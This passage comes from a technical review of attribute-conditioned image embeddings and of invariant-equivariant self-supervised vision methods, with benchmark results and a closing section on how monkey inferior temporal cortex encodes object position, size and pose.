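The maps also help on less artificial images, though the gains vary. On ShotBench, a collection labelled with camera attributes, clustering accuracy rose from 51.9% to 65.9% for camera angle and from 30.3% to 74.6% for shot framing, but only from 23.3% to 25.9% for lighting. On everyday photographs from a collection that the network had not trained on, average precision for colour rose from 19.7% to 24.7%.

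### Why the attribute must already have been in the embedding

The affine map receives only v and the attribute's name, and the name is the same for every image. Like any readout, it therefore cannot restore colour information that CLIP has dropped.

A stronger statement holds for linear readouts. Let a be a list of probe weights. Then

a · v′ = (Wᵀa) · v + a · b,

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. A weighted sum of the transformed numbers is just another weighted sum of the original ones plus a constant, so a linear probe can read nothing from v′ that it could not have read from v. The map changes the distances. The squared distance between two transformed images is |W(v₁ − v₂)|², in which b has cancelled out. This explains another result on Clevr-4, where a version of the method with only the shift b left accuracy at 32.2%.

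In the robot code (10 × class, arm), W can shrink the class number so that k-means splits by arm length. In the code that puts arm length in a different place for each class, W can add the two places to give all the robots a common arm axis. But no W can unscramble the scrambled arm lengths, although the information is there. So the 59.0% on count could mean that CLIP has lost some of the information about number, or that it holds the information in a form that weighted sums can't use.

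Emphasising one attribute doesn't have to erase the others. Fioresi and colleagues applied the colour map to the CIFAR-10 photographs and identified the object in each one from its five nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 97.7% before the map and 97.5% after it. A blue aeroplane moved closer to blue cars but was still nearer to other blue aeroplanes. However, the map disturbed the match between pictures and words. When the researchers instead identified objects by comparing each picture with the names of the ten objects, the map reduced accuracy from 86.1% to 52.6%.

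### Selecting an attribute without training

CLAY, the method of Lim and colleagues, also leaves the image embeddings fixed, but needs neither labelled images nor a list of the correct classes:

1. A language model receives the attribute and writes about 100 phrases, such as "a photo of running" for actions.
2. CLIP's text encoder converts the phrases into embeddings, and a standard decomposition finds the 50 directions along which they vary most.
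3. The program rotates all the image embeddings together so that their average lines up with the average of the phrases. CLIP tends to put pictures and texts in different regions, and the rotation closes the gap without changing the distances between pictures.
4. It projects the images onto the 50 directions and compares them there.

On Clevr-4, CLAY raised CLIP's average precision from 19.9% to 67.9% for colour and from 61.7% to 72.1% for shape. The gains were smaller for texture (18.1% to 22.2%) and count (13.9% to 21.8%). A version without both the rotation and the accompanying curvature correction averaged only 2.2 points less, so most of the benefit came from the projection.

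Lim and colleagues warn that CLAY may fail to recover attributes that the original embedding does not encode, but CLIP probably does encode texture. With a larger CLIP model, CLAY scored 24.9% on texture, while the trained affine map scored 75.9% with a CLIP model of the same size. The two tests split the images differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points. CLAY probably scored low because the phrases about texture gave it the wrong directions in the embedding space.

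Phrases can also bring in the wrong attribute. Wang and colleagues found that the directions from words for colour, shape, texture and count overlap more, in every pair, than random directions would. Projecting an image onto the colour directions therefore keeps some information about shape. In one search for images of the same colour as a gear, unchanged CLIP returned only gears, and ordinary projection still returned several gears of the wrong colour. The problem was worst in the weaker colour directions, which separated colours less well and shapes better than the stronger ones did. Wang and colleagues drop these weaker directions, and remove directions belonging to the unwanted attributes before projecting. Across their clustering measures, this improved on an earlier projection method by an average of 22%.

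Another option is to use a model that can already answer questions about images. Kawarada, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models*, ask a frozen model to describe an attribute of an image, such as its colour, in one word. They use the model's internal representation at the end of the prompt, just before it answers, as the embedding, rather than the word itself. On rendered cars, with a strict version of average precision, CLIP scored 5.8% for colour, a projection of CLIP 7.6%, and this method 14.7%. For background colour, the scores were 6.8%, 7.9% and 17.8%.

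All three approaches used the same kind of CLIP image encoder, but the question-answering model received the encoder's patch lists, not just one summary list per picture, so some of the improvement may come from information that the summary lacks. The model's internal representation averaged 44.5% over all the attributes tested, while embeddings of its written answers averaged no more than 29.8%. Shkolnikov found a similar gap with probes for finger angles.

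### Training the encoder to follow an instruction

The methods so far start from a frozen model. Others train an encoder to take the image and the attribute together. *Omni-Attribute* (Chen, Siarohin and colleagues, 2025) does this to copy a chosen attribute from one picture into a newly generated one. Xu and colleagues do it for clustering. Their system, CIM-Embed, retrains the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which also accepts instructions, on products from Amazon.

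The training uses a contrastive loss in which the instruction determines which products belong together. A red wooden cup and a blue wooden cup are a matching pair under "group by material" but a non-matching pair under "group by colour". If the instruction names both attributes, products match only if they have the same material and colour.

The test has 449 grouping tasks covering 5,373 products. Each task uses products of a single type, and none of the 50 types appeared in training. The model embeds each product's picture, title and description along with the instruction. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions, then groups the products without a preset number of groups.

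The score is V-measure, which combines two quantities:

homogeneity = 1 − H(C|K)/H(C),

completeness = 1 − H(K|C)/H(K).

C is a product's true category, K is the group it was put in, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Homogeneity (h) is 1 if each group contains products from only one category, and completeness (c) is 1 if all products in a category are in the same group. V-measure is their harmonic mean, 2hc/(h + c), here multiplied by 100.

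CIM-Embed averaged a V-measure of 95.0, while the best general-purpose model, WeMM 9B, averaged 53.1. A typical task has 30 products in five groups of six, and putting every product in its own group would score 64, which is higher than WeMM's average. That grouping has a homogeneity of 1 and a completeness of log 5/log 30 = 0.47. The difference between the models is clearer on the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. CIM-Embed scored 0.92 and WeMM scored 0.24.

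Xu and colleagues also tested whether the models could sort all the products by type. The table gives V-measure for both tests.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-Embedding | By product type | By instructed attribute |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 89.3 | 50.9 |
| Product type only | 96.2 | 43.9 |
| Instructions only | 75.5 | 95.0 |
| Product type, then instructions mixed with product type | 97.1 | 93.9 |

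Training for product type alone made the model better at recognising types and worse at everything else, much as Higgins and colleagues would predict. But Xu and colleagues did not train probes on that model, so it may still have encoded the other attributes while other differences between the products affected the grouping more. Those could have been differences in design or in the wording of the descriptions, but not in product type, because all the products in a task share it.

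The last row shows that one encoder can do both jobs, but the model computes a new embedding for each instruction, so the result is not evidence that a single embedding can do both.

Xu and colleagues chose HDBSCAN's settings using the correct answers for the test products, which would normally inflate the scores, but the effect here was small. CIM-Embed scored 90.2 with the same fixed settings for every method and 95.2 with settings chosen on other product types. WeMM scored 53.1 in both cases. A more serious limitation for questions about vision is that titles and descriptions can include an attribute such as colour, so the model may not always have needed the picture. CLAY, which used only pictures, scored 51.9 on the same tasks.

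### Following instructions outside the training domain

Xu and colleagues then tested the product-trained encoders on three collections of images without further training, again using the correct labels to choose the clustering settings. On Clevr-4, the best version averaged 66.5, with 90.1 for colour, 95.1 for shape, 41.8 for texture and 38.9 for count. The version trained on instructions alone averaged 64.2 with the right instruction but only about 5 with instructions for other attributes. A clustering algorithm could therefore recover little about shape from the embedding for "colour".

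On playing cards, the same version scored 88.8 for rank and 88.3 for suit. A related version, with product-type training added, scored 78.0 for rank but 0.5 for suit, because it put 7,828 of the 8,029 cards in one group.

Instructions made little difference on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues asked for the photographs to be grouped either into animals and vehicles or by the object's usual environment (land, air or water). On the animal and vehicle grouping, the version trained on instructions alone scored 29.7 with the correct instruction and about 36 with the environment instruction. The original model scored 10.9, so retraining had improved the groups, but the model was not reliably following the instructions.

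### A fixed embedding or an encoder that knows the task

Lim and colleagues compared fixed-embedding versions of their method, CLAY, with two models that read the attribute along with every image. On Clevr-4, the best of these versions averaged 53.0% precision, compared with 60.2% for Qwen3-VL-Embedding and 71.7% for VLM2Vec. On synthetic pictures of everyday objects, CLAY scored highest, at 80.7%, compared with 75.5% for Qwen3-VL-Embedding and 73.4% for VLM2Vec.

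An encoder can outscore CLAY even if the fixed embedding contains the attribute. When Fioresi and colleagues transformed all the Clevr-4 embeddings with their trained map, average precision reached 85.6%, higher than VLM2Vec's score, although their map had the advantage of training on labelled Clevr-4 scenes. The original model's embeddings may also contain more attribute information than its score of 50.9 suggests, compared with CIM-Embed's 95.0, because retraining both changed the encoder and supplied hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. An affine map trained on the original model's embeddings with the same labels would separate the two effects, but Xu and colleagues do not report one.

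A fixed CLIP embedding with a selectable linear readout is enough to group images by colour or shape, and nearly enough for texture. Someone still has to supply the class names or labelled examples. It is unclear whether this is enough for count, which may need to be specified to the encoder in advance.

Switching to a different attribute is faster with a fixed embedding, because the stored numbers only need to be multiplied by a new matrix, whereas an encoder that takes the instruction as input must process every image again. In Lim and colleagues' test with 100 images, switching to a second attribute took CLAY 0.13 seconds and the two models that take instructions about 13 seconds each. Reprocessing the images can recover details that a fixed embedding has lost, but only if the user has kept the originals.

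## Networks trained to be invariant and equivariant at once

Engineers can train an encoder to keep information about transformations, as Xiao and colleagues did with their leave-one-out method. Many later methods also give the network a description of the transformation. This description is already available, because the program that makes two views of an image chooses the angle, crop or colour shift between them.

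### Predicting the transformation or its result

One approach, parameter prediction, adds a small network that is trained to predict the transformation between two views of an object from the main network's outputs for those views. It cannot succeed if the outputs are invariant to the transformation. AugSelf, a method from 2021, adds this task to SimCLR.

Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*, don't count parameter prediction as true equivariance. It shows that g can be read from the two codes, but it doesn't guarantee a rule for getting from one code to the other. The alternative is to train a predictor p that receives z and g and has to produce z′, with the loss

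‖p(z, g) − z′‖².

This is closer to the definition H(g·x) = g·H(x), with p replacing g on the right-hand side. Its weakness is that an invariant code also satisfies the definition. Suppose g lengthens a robot's arms by g units, and the predictor computes z + g·b, where b is a list of trained numbers. The code (class, arm) predicts perfectly with b = (0, 1), but so does the code (class, 0) with b = (0, 0), so the loss does not favour the code that keeps the arm length.

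Garrido and colleagues found this collapse in practice. Two earlier methods, SEN and EquiMod, used a predictor that multiplies z and the parameters of g by a single table of weights. When the transformation was a rotation, the trained table had zeros in the four columns that multiply the rotation parameters, and the rest of it returned z almost unchanged, so the training had turned back into ordinary invariance training.

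### SIE and its benchmark

SIE, short for Split Invariant-Equivariant, uses a predictor whose output must depend on g. A second network, the hypernetwork, takes the four numbers that describe a rotation and outputs the predictor's whole table of weights, M(g). The prediction is M(g)z. The hypernetwork only computes weighted sums of its four inputs, with no constant added.

This blocks the collapse. If z were the same in every view, a perfect prediction would require M(g)z = z for every rotation. The left side is a weighted sum of the four numbers in g, and the right side doesn't depend on them, so the two sides can be equal for all rotations only if z is zero. Another term in the loss prevents this by making every output vary from image to image.

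The "split" refers to the representation, the 512 numbers that a ResNet-18 network produces for each image. The first 256 go to a head whose outputs should match across views, and the other 256 go to a head whose outputs should match only after the predictor has applied the rotation. Another term discourages correlations among all the outputs, so that the two heads don't duplicate each other.

Ordinary photographs rarely come with a record of each object's pose, so Garrido and colleagues built a dataset, 3DIEBench, from 52,472 three-dimensional models in 55 classes. They rendered each model 50 times, producing over 2.5 million images. Each of the three rotation angles varies between −90 and 90 degrees, and the floor and the light vary in hue. The light also moves, so that shadows don't reveal the pose.

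The benchmark has three tests, all using frozen representations of objects that were not in the network's training data. In the first, a linear probe predicts the object's class. In the second, a three-layer network takes the representations of two views of an object and estimates the rotation between them. In the third, another linear probe estimates the hues of the floor and light.

In *EquiCaps*, Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues (2025) compared the main methods on this benchmark with their own. EquiCaps uses capsules, which are groups of units. Each capsule outputs the probability that some entity is present and a 4 × 4 matrix for its pose. The network is trained to keep the probabilities the same across views. It is also trained so that multiplying the pose matrices of one view by the known rotation matrix gives those of the other view, so there is no trained predictor to collapse.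 In the table, VICReg is the invariant method on which SIE is based. The last column comes from 3DIEBench-T, a version of the benchmark in which the objects also change position.

| Method | Class | Rotation (R²) | Colour (R²) | Rotation (R²) when objects also shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, one network per task | 86.5% | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| VICReg | 84.3% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| SimCLR | 86.7% | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
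| SimCLR + AugSelf | 87.4% | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| EquiMod | 87.4% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| SIE | 82.9% | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| EquiCaps | 83.2% | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

SIE predicted rotation much better than VICReg but scored just over a point lower on classification. AugSelf, which only predicts parameters, predicted rotation slightly better than SIE and classified better than either invariant method. Garrido and colleagues point out that AugSelf's rotation score benefits from training on the same task as the test. This matters little for someone who only wants to know the angle.

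SIE's advantage is that it can predict the code of a view it hasn't seen, given another view's code and a rotation. Of the codes for the object's 50 views, the correct one was closest to SIE's prediction 30% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. EquiMod scored 5%, even with SIE's predictor, and EquiCaps scored 48%. AugSelf cannot make such predictions.

### What the split and the predictor each contribute

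SIE did not keep class information out of the half of its representation meant for rotation. Classification from that half was still 80.3% accurate, against 82.1% from the invariant half. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the rotations are so large that the network has to identify an object to predict how it will look afterwards.

The invariant half scored 0.23 on rotation, which may mean that it contained no information about pose. When Konstantinou and colleagues tested the final outputs of five other methods, every one scored 0.24 on both versions of the benchmark. This suggests that a readout with no information about pose scores 0.24 on this test. If so, SIE's gain over VICReg is proportionally larger than it looks.

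Garrido and colleagues also changed SIE one part at a time. When they exempted half of the representation from the invariance objective but didn't train that half on a prediction task, the rotation score was only 0.44, so removing the objective was not enough. Adding the hypernetwork predictor to VICReg without splitting the representation gave 0.67 on rotation and 84.1% on classification. Most of the gain therefore came from a prediction task that the network couldn't avoid. Splitting the representation raised the rotation score to 0.73 but lowered classification accuracy by about one percentage point.

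In another comparison, dropping pose invariance from SimCLR's training hurt classification and helped rotation prediction only slightly. SimCLR normally treated two poses of an object as matching views. When Garrido and colleagues instead kept the pose the same in both views and used ordinary image augmentations, the class probe's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 71.2%, while the rotation score rose only from 0.50 to 0.54.

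SIE also retained information only about the transformations it was trained on. When trained on rotation alone, it scored 0.07 on colour, well below SimCLR. Training it on both raised colour to 0.98 but lowered rotation to 0.67 and classification to 80.9%. AugSelf, trained on both in the same study, scored 0.98 on colour, 0.75 on rotation and 85.3% on classification.

On the harder version of the test, with shifting objects, SIE's rotation score fell to 0.45, almost the same as SimCLR's, and training it on the shifts as well only raised the score to 0.48. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that networks without capsules lack an explicit mechanism for pose. But their own results include a counterexample, AugSelf, which used an ordinary ResNet-18. When trained on both transformations, AugSelf scored 0.69 on rotation and 0.64 on position, against 0.71 and 0.62 for EquiCaps, and was nearly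 three points better than EquiCaps at classification.

### Letting examples choose the transformation

All these methods require choosing before training which transformations the representation will keep. Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Symmetries*, proposed ContextSSL, which postpones this choice until the representation is used. The user supplies a context, a short sequence of examples (x, a, y), where x is an image, y is a transformed version of it, and a lists some parameters of the transformation. A transformer reads the context before it encodes a new image, so changing the context can change the output without retraining.

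In the main experiment, x and y always differed in both rotation and colour, but a specified only one of these changes. The training loss is lower when the output for x and a matches the output for y. If a specifies the rotation, the network can use it to predict the new pose but not the new colour, so it does best by matching on pose and ignoring colour. If a specifies the colour change instead, the network does best by matching on colour and ignoring pose.

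The table shows how well rotation and colour could be read from one trained model as the number of example pairs grew.

| Parameters in the context | Attribute tested (R²) | 0 pairs | 2 pairs | 14 pairs | 126 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | rotation | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rotation | colour | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Colour | rotation | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Colour | colour | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

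Fourteen pairs removed nearly all the colour information from the output, or much of the rotation information. Removal was less complete on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the transformations were cropping and blurring. A context that listed only the crop lowered the score for blur from 0.92 to 0.62 with fourteen pairs, but the score rose to 0.69 with 126 pairs.

ContextSSL could also collapse into invariance, because the network can ignore a. Gupta and colleagues prevented this by also training the network to predict the parameters, and without this task the model failed to learn equivariance. They also had to randomly hide 90% of the earlier pairs during training, because the network could otherwise use the contexts to tell matching images from non-matching ones.

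With an empty context, the output already encoded both rotation and colour, so the context was useful mainly for discarding information. The main experiment doesn't show that discarding it helped, because Gupta and colleagues measured classification only on the encoder's representation, before the context had any effect. That representation scored 80.4%, against 85.3% for SimCLR. The clearest benefit came from a separate experiment in which an object's correct label depended on which transformation the context listed. Under the colour context, accuracy rose from 8.9% with no examples to 82.4% with two pairs. A context can thus determine which task a network performs, much as the word "colour" does for a conditional embedding. But it can select only from transformations whose parameters were available in training, so someone still has to choose those transformations beforehand.

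### Tests on ordinary photographs

Rendered objects are convenient for measuring pose, but they don't show whether equivariance training improves a general-purpose network. Two newer methods address this with photographs.

In *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning*, Jeon, Jang and colleagues (2025) start from the usual design, in which one encoder feeds an invariant head and an equivariant head. They argue that the two tasks overlap. Their example is a photograph of the Moon in which the same feature can look like a crater or a dome. Knowing which it is helps to work out where the light comes from, and vice versa. Separate heads therefore learn some of the same features twice.

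Their method, STAR, replaces the two heads with a shared pool of 8 or 16 small networks, E₁ to E_N. If v is the encoder's representation, the two outputs are

z_inv = Σ sₖ Eₖ(v) and z_eq = Σ tₖ Eₖ(v),

where the weights s and t depend on the image and come from a separate router for each task. With eight networks, one ended up serving both tasks, five worked mainly for invariance and two mainly for equivariance. Engineers discard the whole pool after training, as they do with ordinary projection heads.

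The table gives average linear-probe accuracy on 11 collections of photographs, after training on 100 ImageNet categories or on STL10, a set of about 100,000 small photographs. The last column gives results for detection, which means finding objects and drawing boxes round them, using a frozen encoder trained on the ImageNet categories. The CARE method makes augmentations act as rotations of the embedding.

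| Method | Average, ImageNet training | Average, STL10 training | Flowers, STL10 training | Detection (average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 68.4% | 45.6% | 60.3% | 48.0 |
| AugSelf | 69.2% | 48.9% | 68.5% | 48.0 |
| EquiMod | 69.7% | 49.5% | 67.1% | 48.5 |
| CARE | 57.5% | 48.7% | 65.8% | 48.4 |
| STAR | 71.2% | 53.1% | 74.0% | 48.9 |

STAR outscored SimCLR by 2.8 points with the larger encoder and by 7.5 with the smaller one. It also classified photographs from its own training collections about 1.5 points more accurately, so recognition didn't suffer. Retained colour could explain the gain on flowers, but it can't easily explain the improvement as a whole. When trained on STL10, STAR improved on all 11 collections, including by 9.6 points on the everyday objects of CIFAR-100, where colour should matter less.

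Not all of STAR's gain over EquiMod comes from reducing redundancy. With STL10 training, the full method beat EquiMod by 3.5 points. Giving EquiMod STAR's deeper predictor and a shortcut connection, but not the shared pool, narrowed the gap by 1.5 points.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, question where the equivariance task should be placed. They trained vision transformers on all of ImageNet with MoCo-v3, a later version of MoCo, and added an equivariance loss at different depths. The last column gives the similarity between the final representation of a transformed image and the transformed representation of the original, where 1 is perfect.

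| Layer with the equivariance loss | ImageNet accuracy | Final-layer score for quarter-turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 69.3% | 0.84 |
| 9 | 68.7% | 0.89 |
| 12 (final) | 68.2% | 0.92 |

Moving the loss closer to the output made the final representation more equivariant but worse for naming objects. In their method, SER, Lee and colleagues therefore apply the loss at layer 3, where the representation is still a grid of patch lists, and use the usual invariance training on the final layer. If the second view is a quarter-turn of the first, the program moves the first view's patch lists to their new places on the grid and trains the network to make them match the second view's. The transformation only reorders the code, as in the four-pixel example, so SER needs no trained predictor.

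The network could still collapse in one way, by giving every patch in an image the same list. Moving the lists would then change nothing, and the loss wouldn't penalise this because it contrasts patches only with those of other images. This evidently didn't happen, since a probe at layer 3 could identify the rotation with 93% accuracy.

SER raised detection average precision from 22.5 to 24.2 with a frozen encoder, a larger relative gain than its 0.8 points on ImageNet. It also added 1.1 points on images degraded by noise, blur or weather, and 1.2 on a test that includes small shifts and rotations. Moving the equivariance losses of EquiMod and AugSelf from the final layer to layer 3 improved both methods by 0.6 to 0.7 points, although AugSelf still scored slightly below plain MoCo-v3.

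The benefit depends on applying the equivariance loss to only a few images. SER applied it to 1% of each batch, or about 20 images out of 2,048. With 2%, ImageNet accuracy fell to 68.3%, just below that of the version with no equivariance training.

Apart from detection, all the new tasks used to test STAR and SER are classification tasks. Neither study tests its networks on grouping photographs by pose or colour. Lee and colleagues did find that a probe could identify quarter-turns from SER's final layer with 97% accuracy, but they give no figure for plain MoCo-v3, so it is unclear how much of that accuracy was due to SER.

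### Equivariance or an extra training signal

To separate two possible causes of SER's improvement, Lee and colleagues kept its changes to the training images but set the weight of the equivariance loss to zero. ImageNet accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for MoCo-v3 and 69.3% for full SER, so nearly half of the small gain came from the altered images. They ran this control only on ImageNet classification, so the cause of the larger gain in detection remains unknown.

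Even the part due to the loss need not come from equivariance itself. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning*, prove that a perfectly equivariant code can be useless for classification. In their example, the input is an image with the transformation's parameters written beside it, so an encoder can be equivariant by copying the parameters and ignoring the image. A robot code that contained only arm length would have the same fault.

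They argue that equivariance training helps classification when the network needs to recognise the object to work out the transformation. In a simplified version of their model, the class C and the transformation A are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the image is the single number X = A + C. If X is 0 or 2, it reveals A. If X is 1, as it is half the time, A could be either 0 or 1, but knowing C determines which. Knowing the class therefore adds, on average, half a bit of information about the transformation to what the image provides. Similarly, recognising a horse in a photograph makes it easier to tell that the photograph is upside down.

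Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 to identify one of seven transformations and then probed them for object class. Learning to identify quarter-turns or vertical flips gave more than 60% accuracy. The other five transformations, which included greyscale, blurring and mirror flips, gave little more than the 34% of an untrained network. Greyscale could be detected easily without any knowledge of the object, and recognising the object gave little help with detecting blur or mirror flips. The degree of equivariance didn't predict which transformations would help. There was a similar mismatch in Jeon and colleagues' tests, where CARE's STL10-trained network had one of the highest equivariance scores but slightly lower average accuracy than AugSelf's and EquiMod's.

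Some of Wang and colleagues' results do favour equivariance itself. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with one whose architecture is equivariant to quarter-turns, training both to predict rotation. Without other augmentations, both reached almost 100% on the training task, but the equivariant network had an object accuracy of 72.3%, against 56.9% for the ordinary one. With cropping and flipping, the figures were 82.5% and 57.3%. Both networks in each pair had the same training signal, so it can't explain the difference. But an architecture suited to rotated images might also do better under other kinds of training, which this comparison doesn't test. SimCLR with an ordinary network also still scored higher, at 89.5%.

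## Position, size and pose in monkey inferior temporal cortex

Monkeys and people learn to recognise objects without anyone choosing augmentations for them. The traditional account is that the ventral stream discards position, size and pose step by step until only identity is left. *Feature integration and object representations along the dorsal stream visual hierarchy* (Perry and Fallah, 2014) describes the steps. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to edges of a particular orientation. V2 neurons signal which side of an edge belongs to an object, V4 neurons respond to angles and curves, and neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT) respond to complex shapes, faces and hands. The review calls IT responses invariant to position and size. If that were exactly true, IT would hold the exemplar code from the robot drawing, and no readout of IT could recover an object's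 position or apparent size.

### Tolerance in single neurons

Most of the evidence for this account comes from recording single neurons while a monkey looks at the same object in different places, sizes or views. Comparing these changes fairly is difficult, because a small shift may alter the image less than a large rotation does. Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, therefore equalised the changes. They rotated ten computer-rendered objects, including a camel, a shoe and four cars, in depth by 30 and by 75 degrees. For each rotation, they added up how much the pixels had changed, then shifted, shrank or tilted the original picture until its pixels had changed by the same amount. Matching the 75-degree rotation took, on average, a shift of 2.7 degrees of visual angle (about half the object's length), a reduction to 71% of the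 original size, or a tilt of 40 degrees.

They recorded 127 neurons in the IT cortex of two monkeys. For each neuron, they correlated its responses to the ten original pictures with its responses to the ten altered ones. A high correlation means the neuron kept its preferences, for example by still responding more to the camel than to the shoe. After the larger step, about 42% of the neurons had a significant correlation for changes of size and position, but only 28% did for tilts and rotations in depth. With only ten objects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so some neurons below that threshold may have been weakly tolerant.

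Tolerance to size and position also appeared sooner than tolerance to tilt and rotation. Ratan Murty and Arun trained a linear classifier to name the objects from the neurons' responses to the original pictures and tested it on the altered ones. For the larger changes, its accuracy peaked about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared when size changed, about 120 milliseconds when position changed, and later for tilts and rotations. VGG-16, an image-recognition network, was also more tolerant of changes in size and position than of rotation, but a simple model of V1 was not.

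Tolerance of this kind is much weaker than F(g·x) = F(x), because scaling all of a neuron's responses by the same factor does not change the correlation. Suppose a neuron fires 40, 20 and 10 times a second for a camel, a car and a shoe on the right of the screen, and 20, 10 and 5 times a second when they are on the left. Every response has halved, but the correlation between the two sets of responses is 1.

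Other recordings contradicted the traditional account more directly. DiCarlo and Maunsell (2003) found that neurons in anterior IT could be highly sensitive to an object's position. To reconcile this with earlier reports of tolerance, they suggested that sensitivity might depend strongly on the object's size, or that long experience of seeing objects in fixed places, or distracting objects on either side, might have sharpened it.

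### Reading position, size and pose from V4 and IT

Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, studied whole populations of neurons instead of one neuron at a time. They rendered 64 three-dimensional objects from eight categories (animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables). They gave each object a random position, size and pose, with low, medium or high variation, and pasted it onto a randomly chosen photograph of a real scene, so that the category couldn't be guessed from the scene. This produced 5,760 images.

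The researchers recorded from 126 sites in V4 and a larger number in IT while monkeys viewed the images. For comparison, they used the raw pixels and a model of V1. They then trained linear readouts on some of the images and tested them on others. Some readouts classified the object by category, and others estimated properties such as its position, size, pose, perimeter and aspect ratio.

The IT population did better than the earlier stages on all of these properties, including position, which textbooks usually treat as a low-level feature. Hong and colleagues also measured how well people made the same judgements. Readouts from IT reached human levels, and people's pattern of accuracy across the properties matched IT better than V4.

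A weighted sum could use more of the information in IT than in the earlier stages, although the information itself had not increased. This is the second of the four questions. Hong and colleagues make this claim only for complex, natural-looking images, and the background probably explains why. V1 is laid out like a map of the visual field. If an object appears on a blank screen, the active part of the map shows where it is. If the object is in front of a busy street scene, the whole map is active, and a readout has to identify the object's share of the activity. A system that has separated the object from the scene can more easily report its position and size, as well as its category.

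V4 already represents an object's position partly separately from its background. *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* describes recordings from monkeys shown realistic scenes in which the object and background could be varied independently. V4 represented the object's position along a direction at right angles to those for several background features. A linear readout can therefore recover position despite changes in those features.

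Hong and colleagues compared the recordings with a network that they had trained only to categorise photographs. Linear readouts of position, size and pose nevertheless all worked best from the network's last hidden layer. This matched the pattern that they had found across brain areas. Training for recognition therefore need not make these properties harder to read out, at least when objects vary widely and appear on cluttered backgrounds.

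### How tolerant neurons can preserve position

Two neurons are enough to show how tolerance and position information can coexist. Neuron A, described above, responds twice as strongly to objects on the right. Neuron B has the same preferences among objects but responds twice as strongly to those on the left.

| Object and place | Neuron A | Neuron B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel, right | 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
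| Car, right | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Shoe, right | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Camel, left | 20 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Car, left | 10 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Shoe, left | 5 | 10 | 15 | −5 |

Both neurons would get a perfect score for position tolerance on Ratan Murty and Arun's measure. The sum A + B identifies the object wherever it is, and the sign of A − B shows which side it is on. Neither neuron could do this alone, because if A fires 20 times a second, for example, the object could be a car on the right or a camel on the left. DiCarlo and Cox's simulated neurons worked in much the same way.

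Large receptive fields can also preserve information about position. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field where an object can affect its response, and these fields are much larger in IT than in V1. Doubling the width of every field halves the rate at which each neuron's response changes as an object moves. Information about position is proportional to the square of that rate, so each neuron provides a quarter as much. But each field covers four times the area, so an object falls within four times as many fields. The total information therefore stays the same, provided that the fields cover the visual field evenly and the neurons' random variability is independent.

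### What changed when monkeys learned eight objects

If the ventral stream recognises objects by discarding other information, as a monkey gets better at recognising certain objects, its ventral stream should lose some information about their position and size. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, compared three untrained monkeys with three trained to distinguish eight objects: a bear, an elephant, a person, an apple, a car, a dog, a chair and a plane. The images showed these objects in greyscale at random positions, sizes and rotations on unrelated backgrounds. In each trial, the monkey saw an image for a tenth of a second and then chose between standard views of two objects.

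The researchers measured accuracy as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 is chance. During training, the average rose from 0.50 to 2.82. The two monkeys with training records needed about 27,000 and 18,000 trials.

Recording began six to eight months after training. Monkeys in both groups kept their eyes on a central dot while images appeared, so the trained group was not performing the task. To compare the groups fairly, Sörensen and colleagues repeatedly drew 159 recording sites from each, with equal numbers from each monkey and similar reliability in the two groups. A linear readout of object identity reached a d′ of 3.31 in the trained group and 2.70 in the untrained group. If misses and false alarms are equally common, these values correspond to 95% and 91% correct.

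Untrained IT therefore already had most of what the task required. Matching the trained monkeys' behaviour took about 142 sites from untrained monkeys and about 73 from trained ones. (The paper lists these two numbers in the opposite order, but it concludes that trained IT needs fewer sites, which implies the order given here.) Sörensen and colleagues conclude that most of the learning took place in areas that receive input from IT.

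They then trained linear readouts to estimate non-identity attributes, for which the monkeys had never been rewarded, and scored each readout by the correlation between its estimates and the true values. Eccentricity is the object's distance from the centre of gaze.

| Attribute | Trained minus untrained | 95% interval | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0.120 | 0.066 to 0.181 | +21% |
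| Vertical position | 0.100 | 0.023 to 0.168 | +21% |
| Size | 0.133 | 0.035 to 0.224 | +50% |
| Eccentricity | 0.155 | 0.079 to 0.241 | +34% |
| Rotation, x axis | 0.034 | −0.067 to 0.142 | not significant |
| Rotation, y axis | 0.032 | −0.062 to 0.137 | not significant |
| Rotation, z axis | 0.055 | −0.035 to 0.150 | not significant |

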